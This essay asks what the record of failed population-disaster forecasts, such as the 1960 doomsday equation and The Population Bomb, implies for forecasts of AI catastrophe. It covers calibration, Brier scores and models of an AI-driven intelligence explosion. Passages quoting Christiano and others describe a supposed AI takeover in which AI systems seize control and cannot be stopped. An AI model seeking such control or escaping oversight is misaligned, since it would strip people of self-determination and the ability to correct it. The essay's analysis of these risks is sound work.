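# What the record of population-disaster forecasts says about forecasts of AI catastrophe

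## Alarm forecasts, AI catastrophe claims and what calibration means

*Doomsday* by Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), a paper in the journal *Science*, extended two thousand years of population growth along a single curve and projected that the human population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. On that day, about 8.3 billion people were alive, according to the United Nations figure in DeGeurin's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026). *The Doom Franchise* by the computer scientist Recht (2026) compares the overpopulation alarms of the 1960s and 1970s with forecasts that artificial intelligence (AI) will kill everyone. Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023) drew the same comparison.

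DeGeurin traces the fear that a growing population would outrun its food supply to the English economist Thomas Malthus (1766–1834). Since the 1930s, experts have forecast disaster from too many people, too few people, and too many unmarried men. A warning can go wrong in several ways, and how much this record should count against a warning about AI depends on what went wrong in the earlier ones.

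### The four steps of an alarm forecast

An *alarm forecast* is a public prediction that a current trend will cause large-scale harm unless people act. Every such forecast has four steps, though some may be implicit. The *trend step* extends a measured quantity into the future. The *response step* is an assumption about whether and how people, markets and governments will react to the trend. The *harm step* is an account of how the trend causes the disaster. The *certainty step* gives the forecast a date, a probability or some degree of confidence.

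An imaginary town uses 10 million liters of water a day and has a reservoir that can supply 15 million. Consumption has grown by 5 percent a year for a decade. The town's engineer extends that growth and finds that consumption will pass supply in a little over eight years. She assumes that nobody will raise the price of water, mend the pipes or drill a well. She reasons that once the taps run dry, the hospital and the cannery will close and most residents will leave. She then announces, with 90 percent confidence, that the town will be empty within ten years.

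Her trend step fails if the cannery, which caused most of the growth, moves away in the third year and consumption levels off well below the limit. Her response step fails if the council acts, for example by stopping half of the leaks in pipes that lose a fifth of the water entering them. That cuts consumption by a tenth, which at 5 percent growth postpones the shortage by about two years. In the ninth year her forecast will look wrong, but the shortage is still coming, and only a further response such as a second well would prevent it.

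The harm step can fail even when the trend and the response go as she expected. Consumption reaches the limit, the council does nothing, and the residents let their lawns die and stay. Giving up lawns could itself count as a response, so the line between the two steps sometimes depends on how we classify what people do. We can classify the error by looking at what the forecaster had allowed for. If she had foreseen that people would save water and claimed that they would leave anyway, her error lies in the harm step. The certainty step can also be wrong on its own, as when the taps run dry and the town empties just as she described, but not until the fourteenth year.

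The certainty step can also go wrong in a less obvious way. Suppose the engineer had given a 90 percent chance that growth continues, a 50 percent chance that the town then fails to respond adequately, and a 60 percent chance that the shortage would then drive most people out. The chance of the whole chain is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 27 percent. The 90 percent she announced was her confidence in the trend. Trends are usually the best-measured part of an alarm forecast, and forecasters can easily carry their confidence in them over to the parts that rest on guesswork.

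Now suppose that the council mended the pipes and sank the well because of her warning. The warning was a good one, even though her prediction proves false. This is a *self-defeating forecast*, and a visitor who finds the town with water in its taps cannot tell it from a false alarm without learning why the council acted. Many people who raise alarms hope for this outcome. Rocha (2026), who discussed the 1960 paper with von Foerster, recalls in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* that von Foerster wanted humanity to do something about population growth. The 1960 paper's subtitle made the response step explicit, since the date held only "if it grows as it has grown in the last two millenia". Other people tend to drop such conditions when they repeat a forecast.

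### What AI catastrophe claims assert

An *AI catastrophe claim* is a claim that advanced AI may kill a large share of humanity or permanently take control from it. People who make such claims mean them literally. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) write in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that if any company or group builds an artificial superintelligence (a machine far more capable than any human) with anything like current techniques, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die", and they add, "We do not mean that as hyperbole."

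Paul Christiano is more concerned with loss of control than with deaths. He helped to create the standard method for training AI models on human feedback, and he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. In lectures in Toronto that November, which the journalist Wells (2026) reported in *Driverless*, he spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He meant that AI systems with goals would "call the shots" on Earth as humans do today, and that anyone who tried to stop them, even the US president, would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during the takeover or soon after it, but he would regard a takeover without deaths as a catastrophe too, because it would end human self-determination. Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, quotes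 a September statement in which he described the same fear as "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control".

The best-known claim is also the most cautious. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) contains a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

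These claims fill in the four steps to very different degrees. The 2023 sentence is a statement about priorities, with no trend, date or probability. Only extinction could show that its signatories were right, and the absence of extinction could not show that they were wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares make a conditional claim that they treat as almost certain, but they give no date. Their claim would remain untested if governments prevented the building of superintelligence, as the two hope. Only Christiano's claim has an end date, November 2029. But he put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as rapidly as possible, and lower if governments slow it down.

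Claims about jobs and misuse differ from claims of AI catastrophe, although newspapers often conflate them. *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary from the International Institute for Sustainable Development, lists three categories of risk from general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task. Malicious use covers crime, manipulation, cyberattacks and weapons. Malfunctions cover unreliable systems and a possible loss of control. Systemic risks include effects on the labor market. Most AI catastrophe claims concern loss of control, but only part of that category would count as catastrophe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. An episode that people could end at great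 expense would be a disaster, but it would not take control from humanity permanently. According to the same report, expert opinion on the likelihood of loss of control varies greatly.

If AI put half of all office workers out of a job, it would do enormous social harm but would not confirm any claim of AI catastrophe, and a calm labor market would not refute one. The same is true of a wave of fraud carried out with AI. A borderline case would be a group using AI to design a pathogen that killed a large share of humanity. The number of deaths would make this an AI catastrophe, even though the AI did what its users asked.

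### Calibration and the Brier score

One standard check on probability forecasts is *calibration*, the match between the stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a weather service announces a 70 percent chance of rain on a hundred days, it should rain on about seventy of them. If it rains on only forty, the service is overconfident about rain.

The *Brier score* of a set of forecasts is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose the engineer now makes five smaller forecasts for the coming year.

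| Forecast | Stated probability | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption will rise again | 90% | Happened (1) | 0.01 |
| The council will raise the price of water | 80% | Happened (1) | 0.04 |
| The new well will open by autumn | 70% | Did not happen (0) | 0.49 |
| A main pipe will burst | 30% | Did not happen (0) | 0.09 |
| The reservoir will overflow in spring | 10% | Did not happen (0) | 0.01 |

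The squares add up to 0.64, most of it from the engineer's forecast about the well, and dividing by five gives a score of 0.128. Perfect foresight would score 0 and answering 50 percent to everything would score 0.25, so her score is reasonably good.

An imaginary colleague who shares all her leanings but states them as certainties gives 100 percent to the first three events and 0 percent to the other two. He is right about four of the five, but his one miss adds a full point to his total, so his average score is 0.2. His certainty made his score worse than hers, though they leaned the same way on every event. A second imaginary colleague gives 40 percent to every event. Two of the five happened, so his calibration is perfect. His score is still 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 he would get by giving every event 50 percent, because he could not tell likely events from unlikely ones. Calibration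 alone is therefore not enough for a good Brier score, which requires some knowledge of which events are coming.

Five forecasts are far too few to judge calibration. The engineer gave a 70 percent forecast only once, and the failure of one well cannot show whether her 70 percent forecasts are generally too high. Ten such forecasts would hardly be better, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives ten independent events a 70 percent chance each will still see five or fewer of them happen about 15 percent of the time.

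Calibration cannot be measured from a single forecast of an event that can happen only once, because it is a property of a group of forecasts, and one forecast provides no frequency to compare with the stated probability. Suppose one person gives an AI takeover before a certain date a probability of 10 percent, another gives it 50 percent, and the date passes without a takeover. The first person has the lower squared error, 0.01 against 0.25, but the second had also given a 50 percent probability to no takeover. The outcome had a probability of 0.9 under the first forecast and 0.5 under the second, so it favors the first by a factor of 1.8. An observer who had found the two equally credible beforehand should now lean about 64 to 36 toward the first, which is far from showing that the second was wrong. Also, if a forecast of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to record it.

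People who want to judge such a forecast therefore compare it with similar past cases. Those cases are its *reference class*, and the share of them in which the event happened is the *base rate*. If experts had issued twenty alarms of a certain sort and two had come true, the base rate would be 10 percent, and a person who knew nothing else about the twenty-first alarm might start from there. The result depends heavily on which cases are included. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, dismisses AI extinction after listing the population bomb, peak oil, the energy crisis and the zombie apocalypse among catastrophes that never came. Scientists did publish forecasts about population and oil, but no comparable literature predicts a zombie apocalypse, so counting it lowers the base rate artificially.

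### Four alarms about population

Population forecasts are easier to check than the forecasts on that list, because they are in writing and demographers have counted people ever since. Most of them rely on three quantities. The *total fertility rate* is the number of children a woman would have over her life at current birth rates. The *replacement level* is the total fertility rate that keeps a population constant in the long run, about 2.1 where mortality is low. The *sex ratio at birth* is the number of boys born per 100 girls, normally 105 to 107.

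The earliest of the four cases dates from the 1930s, when demographers in Britain and other Western countries projected that falling birth rates would shrink their populations. The second is the 1960 *Science* paper, which projected an infinite population. In 1968 *The Population Bomb*, by the biologist Paul Ehrlich, forecast mass famine in the 1970s. By the early 2000s many parents in China and India were choosing sons, and the sex ratio at birth had risen well above normal. Political scientists warned that millions of men would never find wives and that war would become more likely.

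The alarm about low birth rates is both the oldest and the newest of these four. *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), which *Newsweek* published on that date, reported growing concern in many countries about low birth rates, aging populations and shrinking workforces. According to Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026), fertility is already below replacement level in more than half of all countries, where more than two-thirds of the world's people live.

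## Extending a growth curve: the 1960 doomsday equation and models of AI growth

The 1960 doomsday paper relies almost entirely on extending a trend. Economists and AI researchers now apply nearly the same equation to the world economy and to AI software, so the reason the paper's forecast failed is directly relevant to today's forecasts.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

An account that holds $100 and pays 2 percent a year grows exponentially. It doubles about every 35 years, however large it gets, and never reaches infinity. If the interest rate instead rose in proportion to the balance, the account would pay 2 percent on $100, 4 percent on $200 and 8 percent on $400. The first doubling would take 25 years, the next 12.5 and the one after that about six, and infinitely many doublings would fit into 50 years. This is called *hyperbolic growth*. Because the percentage rate rises with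 size, the formula reaches infinity at a finite date.

For a population, let N be the number of people and a the yearly growth rate, meaning births minus deaths per person. Then

dN/dt = aN

and a constant a gives exponential growth. Biologists often let a fall as N rises, because crowded animals compete for food. That assumption produces an S-shaped curve that levels off, and it fits fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes. Von Foerster and colleagues reversed it for people. Humans can communicate, they reasoned, so they can band together until the whole species plays a single game against nature. A larger population should then have better technology, live better and grow faster. They wrote this as

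a = a₀N^(1/k)

where a₀ and k are constants that the data must supply. Substituting it into the first equation gives

dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k)

and integrating gives

N = C / (t₀ − t)^k

where C combines the other constants and t₀ is the date at which the denominator reaches zero and N becomes infinite. The growth rate works out at k/(t₀ − t), so it depends only on how much time is left. If k is 1, a population with 100 years left grows at 1 percent a year, a population with 50 years left grows at 2 percent, and each doubling uses up half of the remaining time.

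The three authors collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted the formula to them by least squares, leaving out the 1958 figure. They found C = 1.79 × 10¹¹, k = 0.990 and t₀ = 2026.87, or mid-November 2026. The estimates typically lay within about 7 percent of the curve. The date also seemed stable. They calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They put their own error at about ten years, since they had to extend the record by only 4 percent.

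That 4 percent is misleading because almost all of the fitted curve's growth, measured in doublings, lies beyond the observed data. On the curve, the population doubles about five times between the year 0 and 1960, then infinitely many times in the remaining 67 years.

Von Foerster and his coauthors were partly joking. November 13 was von Foerster's birthday, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs, and the fitted date carried an error of plus or minus five and a half years. The historian MacEachern (2026), who went through von Foerster's archive for *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, describes him as a trained magician who never broke character in public. In an early version of the paper, humanity was to "choke" to death rather than be squeezed. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* reported in 1960 that von Foerster did not really believe the population would become infinite. It is therefore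 fairer to test the paper by whether growth kept accelerating, and for how long, than by whether the population became infinite.

### Where the formula broke

The table compares the formula with the World Bank's population counts, which FRED's *Population, Total for World* lists for every year since 1960. The growth columns give the average yearly rate over the following five years.

| Year | Formula | Actual population | Formula's growth | Actual growth |
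|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion | 4.2% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.9 billion | 29% | 0.9% |

The formula's population total was 8 percent too low in 1960 and 12 percent too low in 1975. It matched the actual total in 1994, and by 2020 it was more than three times too high. Anyone who watched only the totals would have thought for over thirty years that the formula worked. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that humanity was still ahead of schedule in 1994, halfway to the date. Umpleby, in *Papers on World Population*, lists his own 1987 article in *Science*, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule".

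World population growth had peaked long before that. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) puts the peak at 2.1 percent in 1968, while Our World in Data's *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*, using United Nations figures, puts it at 2.3 percent in 1963. By about 1974 the growth rate had fallen below the formula's. The total stayed above the curve for another two decades only because the population had built up a lead in the 1960s. In 1987, when Umpleby's article appeared, the population was still 8 percent larger than the formula gave, but it was growing at 1.8 percent a year instead of the 2.5 percent the formula required.

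Growth slowed because women had fewer children. The total fertility rate was about five until the late 1960s and has since halved, according to Our World in Data's *population growth rates*. Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing smaller families. That is true of the equation, in which better living conditions always speed up growth. But the paper ends by calling for the birth rate to be cut to about half, or "just a little above two children" per family, and suggests heavy taxes on larger families. Von Foerster and colleagues had the size of the change about right, but they expected a control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat", to bring it about, and they thought the job would get harder every year.

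Even without the fall in fertility, population could not have followed the curve to its doomsday date. At the start of 2025 the formula requires growth of more than 50 percent a year. About one person in four is a woman of childbearing age, so each would have had to bear more than two children a year.

Later fits have not made the curve a much more reliable guide to dates. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko 2025) refits it with data up to 2023 and finds that it holds only from about 1700 to 2000, with the fitted population becoming infinite in 2030. Growth was slower for most of history, so the 1960 fit had combined two different regimes. Yakovenko also reports that two physicists had earlier tried end dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050 and got values of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14 for the constant k. A modest change in k can therefore offset a twenty-year shift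 in the date. Yakovenko now expects the population to peak around 2030, but this forecast also extends a curve, and United Nations demographers do not expect the decline to begin so soon.

### The same curve fitted to the world economy

Roodman, working for the grant-maker then named Open Philanthropy, repeated the exercise with gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. His series starts in 10,000 BCE at $1.6 billion, based on 4 million people each living on a subsistence income of $400, and ends in 2019 at $74 trillion. He added random shocks to the equation to allow for events like the Black Death. He hoped the randomness would make infinite output merely possible, but when he ran the fitted model forward from 2019, the chance that output would never explode was 1 in 10⁶⁹. The median date for infinite output was 2047, give or take 16 years.

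That number shows how badly a certainty step can go wrong in careful work. It accounts for the randomness of history and the error in the fitted constants but, as Roodman makes clear, not for doubt about whether the equation is the right one. His own checks gave grounds for such doubt. He fitted the model to the data up to each date and compared the next value with simulated paths. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in nine-tenths of the paths, and all four values since 1990 were low. The fitted curve reaches $500 trillion in 2037, which would take average growth of about 11 percent a year from 2019. Between 2000 and 2019, growth averaged less than 4 percent a year.

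Roodman's fit has more theory behind it than the 1960 one. Suppose an economy starts with one unit each of labor, capital, skills and technology and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it reinvests enough to double all four. Doubling the labor, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling the technology doubles it again, to 4. In the next generation reinvestment is also four times as large, so each input rises by 4, from 2 to 6. Tripling every input multiplies output by 9, to 36. Growth accelerates because higher output funds better technology, which raises output further. The economist Robert Solow avoided this result in the 1950s by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, whatever the economy does. Roodman finds that explosive growth is the normal outcome without that assumption, and that it can happen even when ideas are getting harder to find, because the world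 has more to spend on looking for them.

The historical data are weak, though. The first two points in his series are 5,000 years apart, and he quotes the compilers of the standard population estimates, who wrote that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Most people lived near subsistence before 1800, so the early part of the series is mostly population multiplied by a constant. Its good fit to a hyperbola largely repeats the population result and should not count as independent support for it.

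Roodman does not take the infinity literally. Real innovations arrive in separate steps and take time to spread, and a delay of any length keeps the total finite, though it may still become enormous. When he adds natural resources that growth uses up, the explosion in his model turns into collapse. He also points out that his models do not allow for people changing their behavior as circumstances change, the same omission that made the 1960 equation fail.

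### How AI could restore the loop

The same feedback loop drives both curves. More people have more ideas, better ideas raise output, which for most of history meant food, and more food supports more people. As long as each step holds, the population and economy grow faster as they get larger.

The argument that AI will bring back hyperbolic growth begins with why that growth ended. Once families in richer countries stopped having more children as their incomes rose, extra output no longer produced extra thinkers. Countries could still move people from farms and factories into laboratories, but the supply of such people is limited. Machines such as combine harvesters could replace farmhands but could not come up with ideas. On this account, anyone who understood the feedback loop between output and population should have expected the slowdown after the 1960s.

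If an AI system could do research, higher output would again lead to more ideas. A company with more money could buy more chips and run more copies of the system, without waiting twenty-five years for new researchers to be born and educated. The copies' discoveries would raise output, and the extra output would pay for more chips. The growth rate would again rise with the size of the economy until some other step in this cycle failed. Roodman also considers AI the most likely route to another economic explosion.

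*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) examines a faster loop that does not need new chips. AI systems improve the software that runs AI, the same chips then do the work of more researchers, and these improve the software further. The paper's 22 authors include Hinton, Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. They define an intelligence explosion as AI-driven progress so fast that years of advances happen within months.

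Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, write this as

dA/dt = cA^(1 + ε)

which is the 1960 equation with software quality A in place of people and ε in place of 1/k. The value of ε is the difference between two quantities. One, λ, measures how much extra progress comes from extra research labor, and the other, β, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves. The central estimates of Chan and colleagues are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so ε is 0.39.

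With that value, each doubling of software quality takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first takes four and a half months, the next takes 3.4 and the one after that 2.6, and the formula reaches infinity after 19 months. Researchers usually state the condition as a ratio, r = λ/β, which here is about 1.39. If r were 1, every doubling would take four and a half months and growth would be exponential. If r were 0.8 with the same β, each doubling would take about 15 percent longer than the last, and progress would gradually slow. Li and colleagues offer such numbers as illustrations rather than forecasts, and Chan and colleagues treat the infinity as the point where the model breaks down.

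The model therefore already accounts for ideas getting harder to find, through β, and the dispute is about the size of β. Chan and colleagues rely on estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. These assumptions are the weak point, because the estimates come from a period in which human researchers and their budgets grew at a fairly regular pace, and nobody has observed what happens when the research workforce grows a hundredfold in a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists measuring returns to research outside such steady conditions as work still to be done.

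Extra AI researchers may also add less than the models assume. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that, in the benchmark model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model. This implication is hard to believe. More efficient software yields more copies of a system, but a more capable system can do tasks that no number of weaker copies could. A feedback loop that only adds copies may therefore run out of useful work for them.

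Bottlenecks could also limit growth. If AI did 80 percent of research work instantly and humans did the rest at the old pace, research would go only five times faster. Chan and colleagues reply that automation could spread quickly enough to outrun this limit, but they concede that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate. They call the evidence on computing power mixed. If experiments need to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion. Training runs can also take three months or more, and Li and colleagues prove that any fixed delay before improvements feed back into research prevents growth in their model from becoming infinite. Growth still accelerates if r is above 1, because in the long run the total number of doublings is multiplied by r each time the delay elapses. This matches what Roodman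 found for the economy, and growth that is finite but enormous would be little comfort to anyone worried about losing control of AI.

### Whether the loop is closing

AI's share of the work in AI research has risen quickly. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures, in which AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. The share of research and development work that Anthropic's systems completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. Li and colleagues cite OpenAI's count of 3.1 days of AI agent running time for every human workday.

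None of these figures measures r. A laboratory could automate nearly all of its coding and still find that each further improvement takes more work than the last one saved. Li and colleagues therefore conclude that the indicators do not establish a self-accelerating loop, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out more generally that a feedback loop does not imply runaway growth. Chan and colleagues agree that the productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold for an explosion, but they think newer systems are probably getting close. Their reading seems fair, although some of them work for the companies that produced the evidence.

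Fitting a hyperbola to AI progress is unlikely to settle the matter. *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, a joking blog post in the spirit of the 1960 equation, fits a hyperbola to each of five measures of AI progress, and only one of them bends toward a finite date. Li and colleagues calculate how many improvements an observer would have to see to tell accelerating progress from steady progress. If each improvement made software 10 percent better and the observer accepted a 5 percent risk of error, their formula gives about 29 improvements. By then the software would be sixteen times better, and on the figures above more than twelve of the nineteen months would have passed. The formula applies to an observer who sees every improvement as it arrives and knows in advance what acceleration would look like. Real observers would need longer, much as people tracking the world's population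 took two decades to notice that its growth had left the curve.

The failure of the 1960 equation therefore cannot show that the AI loop will stall early. Every hyperbolic fit fails before the date when it reaches infinity, and how much growth happens first depends on which link breaks. Population has not quite tripled since the paper appeared. If a loop in AI software gave out after a threefold gain, that would be about what the industry achieves in a good year, but a loop that gave out after a thousandfold gain could still bring about everything that people like Christiano fear. The equation's close fit to two thousand years of data gave no warning of the break, which came from a change in behavior that the equation left out. For AI, the counterpart would be companies or governments deciding to run fewer automated researchers. Couples usually had their own reasons to have fewer children,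 whereas a company that held back would lose ground to its rivals. But only a handful of companies are at the frontier, and governments can regulate them far more easily than they could the world's families.

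## The Population Bomb: a correct trend and a wrong assumption about the response

Von Foerster and his coauthors assumed that a growing population would keep finding better ways to support itself, but Ehrlich (1968), in *The Population Bomb*, assumed that it could not and forecast that the same growth would cause mass starvation within a few years. Ehrlich was a Stanford biologist who studied how butterflies and the plants they eat evolve together. According to Air & Space's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation*, he and his wife Anne drafted the book from his lecture notes in about three weeks, after the head of the Sierra Club, an American conservation group, asked for one quickly. It sold more than two million copies. Ehrlich's death on 13 March 2026 renewed the argument over how much of it was wrong.

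### From doubling times to famine

Ehrlich opened with doubling times. He estimated that the human population had doubled about once every thousand years until 1650, then in 200 years, then in 80, and that it would double again in 37 at the 1968 growth rate. Populations in poor countries were doubling every 20 to 35 years, and about 40 percent of people there were under 15, so he expected an enormous baby boom as these children grew up. A country whose population doubles in 25 years must also double its food, roads, electricity and doctors in that time to keep living standards from falling.

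Ehrlich also extended the 37-year doubling time for 900 years, which put about a hundred people on every square yard of the planet, oceans included. He called the assumption of continued doubling absurd and used it only to show that growth had to stop, either because people had fewer children or because more people died.

He argued that the deaths were close because harvests in poor countries, which had kept pace with population until about 1958, had since fallen behind. In 1966 the world had 70 million more people than the year before but no more food, so food per person fell by 2 percent. The United States sent a quarter of its wheat crop to India that year. Good weather in 1967 raised food per person by 5 or 6 percent, but it was still below its 1964 level.

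Food per person depends on how fast the food supply grows relative to the population. If the population grows by 2 percent a year and the food supply by 1 percent, food per person falls by about a tenth in ten years. If the food supply grows by 3 percent instead, food per person rises by about a tenth. A forecaster can therefore know population growth almost exactly and still get the direction of the change wrong, because it depends on a percentage point or two of growth in harvests, which vary far more than populations do. Ehrlich knew that a short run of figures is weak evidence. He compared people who cheered every dip in birth rates to someone who sees a sign of spring when the low is five below zero on December 21 and three below on December 22. But his own evidence that food production was falling behind population growth came from nine uneven years and two bad harvests.

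Ehrlich then argued that no remedy could work in time. Most unfarmed land had poor soil, too little water or the wrong climate. By 1984, all the world's desalination plants together could meet perhaps a thirtieth of American water needs. Nobody knew how to farm the open sea. Family planning, which helps couples have the number of children they want, would fail because couples in poor countries wanted many. India's population growth rate had risen from 1.3 percent to nearly 3 percent a year during 16 years of official family planning programs. That left government control of family size, by compulsion if necessary. He put the chance that Americans would do what he proposed at about one in a thousand.

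Ehrlich concluded that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". His dates varied. The Montreal Gazette's *American Scientist Sees Millions Dying of Hunger* (1967), a report on a magazine article he published five months before the book, put the starvation sometime between 1970 and 1985. In the revised edition of 1971, he wrote "1970s and 1980s", but added a more specific forecast that at least ten million people would die of starvation in every year of the 1970s.

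### *Famine 1975!* and *The Limits to Growth*

The brothers William and Paul Paddock had made a similar forecast in 1967. Their book *Famine 1975!* set a date when American food aid would no longer be enough. They proposed to ration the aid by triage, the method by which army doctors pass over the wounded who will die anyway and those who will live anyway, and treat the rest. A 1968 review, World Socialist Movement's *Book Review*, lists India, Haiti and Egypt among the countries they would have abandoned as hopeless, and Libya and Gambia among those that could manage alone. Ehrlich saw "no rational choice" but to adopt some form of the plan, and suggested that West Pakistan might get aid and East Pakistan none.

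These were recommendations as well as forecasts, and following them could have made the forecasts come true. If the United States had stopped shipping wheat to India in 1967 because India was beyond saving, many Indians might have died, and their deaths would have seemed to prove the Paddocks right. The idea persisted for years, and Berg (1975) was still arguing against it in *Fear of Trying*, a draft written at the World Bank.

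*The Limits to Growth* (1972) made the argument with a computer model of the world economy, built by Donella Meadows and her colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for the Club of Rome, an international think tank. The model linked population, food, industry, pollution and nonrenewable resources in feedback loops. As industry used up the rich ores, for example, mining poorer ores took more capital, which left less for farms and factories. In the run that continued existing trends, population and output grew into the twenty-first century and then collapsed. Reason calls this a projection of "imminent" collapse, which puts it too early. In 2008 the Australian researcher Graham Turner compared that run with thirty years of data and found a good match. Economists such as William Nordhaus objected that the model left too little room for new technology and for rising prices, which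 lead people to use less of whatever becomes scarce. Turner's comparison cannot settle the dispute, because it covers years when population and output were still growing in the run. The doomsday equation of 1960 also matched the data well until the behavior it left out began to matter.

### What happened instead

The population row of this table applies Ehrlich's 37-year doubling time to the 1968 population of 3.5 billion. The famine deaths are the economist Stephen Devereux's count, as Air & Space reports it. The death rate and calorie figures come from Reason, and the date for India comes from Bauch's essay *The Bomb That Never Went Off*.

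| Quantity | Ehrlich's claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| World population in 2000 | 6.4 billion at the 1968 rate | 6.2 billion |
| Starvation in the 1970s | Hundreds of millions of deaths | 4 to 5 million famine deaths |
| World death rate | A substantial increase | Fell from 12 per 1,000 in 1968 to 8 in 2023 |
| Food per person | Falling in poor countries | World average up by more than a third since the 1960s |
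| Food in India | Not self-sufficient by 1971, "if ever" | Self-sufficient during the 1970s |

Ehrlich was right that population would keep growing, and it has more than doubled since 1968. Growth has slowed, so there are 8.3 billion people this year instead of the 10.4 billion that a doubling every 37 years would have produced. But the slowdown made almost no difference in the period Ehrlich was worried about.

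The predicted mass starvation did not happen, and the gap between the forecast and the actual toll is too large to explain by timing alone. "Hundreds of millions" means at least 200 million deaths, which is 40 to 50 times the famine toll of the 1970s. It is also more than the estimated 128 million people who died in famines between the 1860s and 2016 (Our World in Data, *Famines*, 2013).

Ehrlich noted that most people who die of hunger do not die in famines, but on the estimates he cited, counting those other deaths still leaves the total far below his forecast. Starving people often die of a disease they are too weak to fight off, and nobody records the cause as hunger. He adopted an estimate of 3.5 million starvation deaths in 1968 and quoted another of 5 million a year among Indian children alone. If those rates had lasted through the 1970s, hunger would have killed between 40 and 55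 million people in the decade, including those who died in famines. That is at most about a quarter of the lowest reading of his forecast, and it would have been a continuation of 1968, when he had forecast something far worse.

Famine deaths fell sharply from the 1960s to the 1970s, but neither new seeds nor new warnings can explain the drop. Human Progress' *Famines kill far fewer people today than they did in the past*, which quotes Our World in Data, notes that famines commonly killed more than 10 million people per decade in the late 1800s and the first half of the 1900s, and did so again in the 1960s. The toll was lower in the 1970s and has since fallen to one or two million per decade. Most of the 1960s deaths came from the famine that the Chinese government caused with the Great Leap Forward, its campaign to collectivize farms and force the growth of industry. That famine lasted from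 1958 to 1962 and had been over for six years when Ehrlich's book came out. Our World in Data's *Deaths from famines by region and decade* (2025) counts victims in the years they died, so those who died from 1960 on fall into the same decade as the book.

Famine also depended less on food supply than Ehrlich supposed. Famines did occur in the 1970s, in Bangladesh, Cambodia and parts of Africa, but war caused most of the deaths. In Our World in Data's account of the 1974 Bangladesh famine, food available per person did not fall. Floods led people to expect a shortage, buyers and traders held on to rice, the price soared, and the poor could not afford it. Ehrlich's harm step, from less food per person to mass death, left out the wars, governments and markets that determine who gets food. That step was therefore weak too, although it was never tested at the scale he feared.

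### The response

Above all, Ehrlich underestimated the Green Revolution, which Kovarik (2026), in *Remembering Paul Ehrlich*, describes as a broad campaign by governments and research institutes to bring high-yield wheat and rice, pesticides and machinery to developing countries. The new seeds mattered because they let farmers use several times as much fertilizer and harvest more grain. Traditional wheat and rice grew tall, and when farmers fertilized them heavily, the heads grew too heavy for the stalks and the plants fell over. Breeders working on wheat in Mexico, among them the American agronomist Norman Borlaug, and on rice at an international institute in the Philippines crossed these plants with dwarf ones. The resulting varieties had short, stiff stalks that could carry a heavy head. They needed plenty of water, so they spread first on irrigated land, and many ripened early enough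 to leave time for another crop in the same year.

Ehrlich himself showed that yields had room to rise. He reported that farmers in poor countries were getting 1,000 to 1,500 pounds of rice from an acre, against 4,000 to 6,000 in the United States, Japan and Italy. According to the United Nations Food and Agriculture Organization, the world's average cereal harvest rose from about 1.4 tonnes per hectare in 1961 to about 4 tonnes in the early 2020s. World population is about 2.4 times what it was in 1968, and there are over a third more calories per person, so the total food supply has roughly tripled.

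Trade and transport moved the food to where people lacked it. Our World in Data compares two famines in northern China that followed similar weather. The one in the 1870s killed between 9 and 13 million people. The one in the 1920s killed about half a million, and one important difference was that relief could travel on transport lines built since the first famine.

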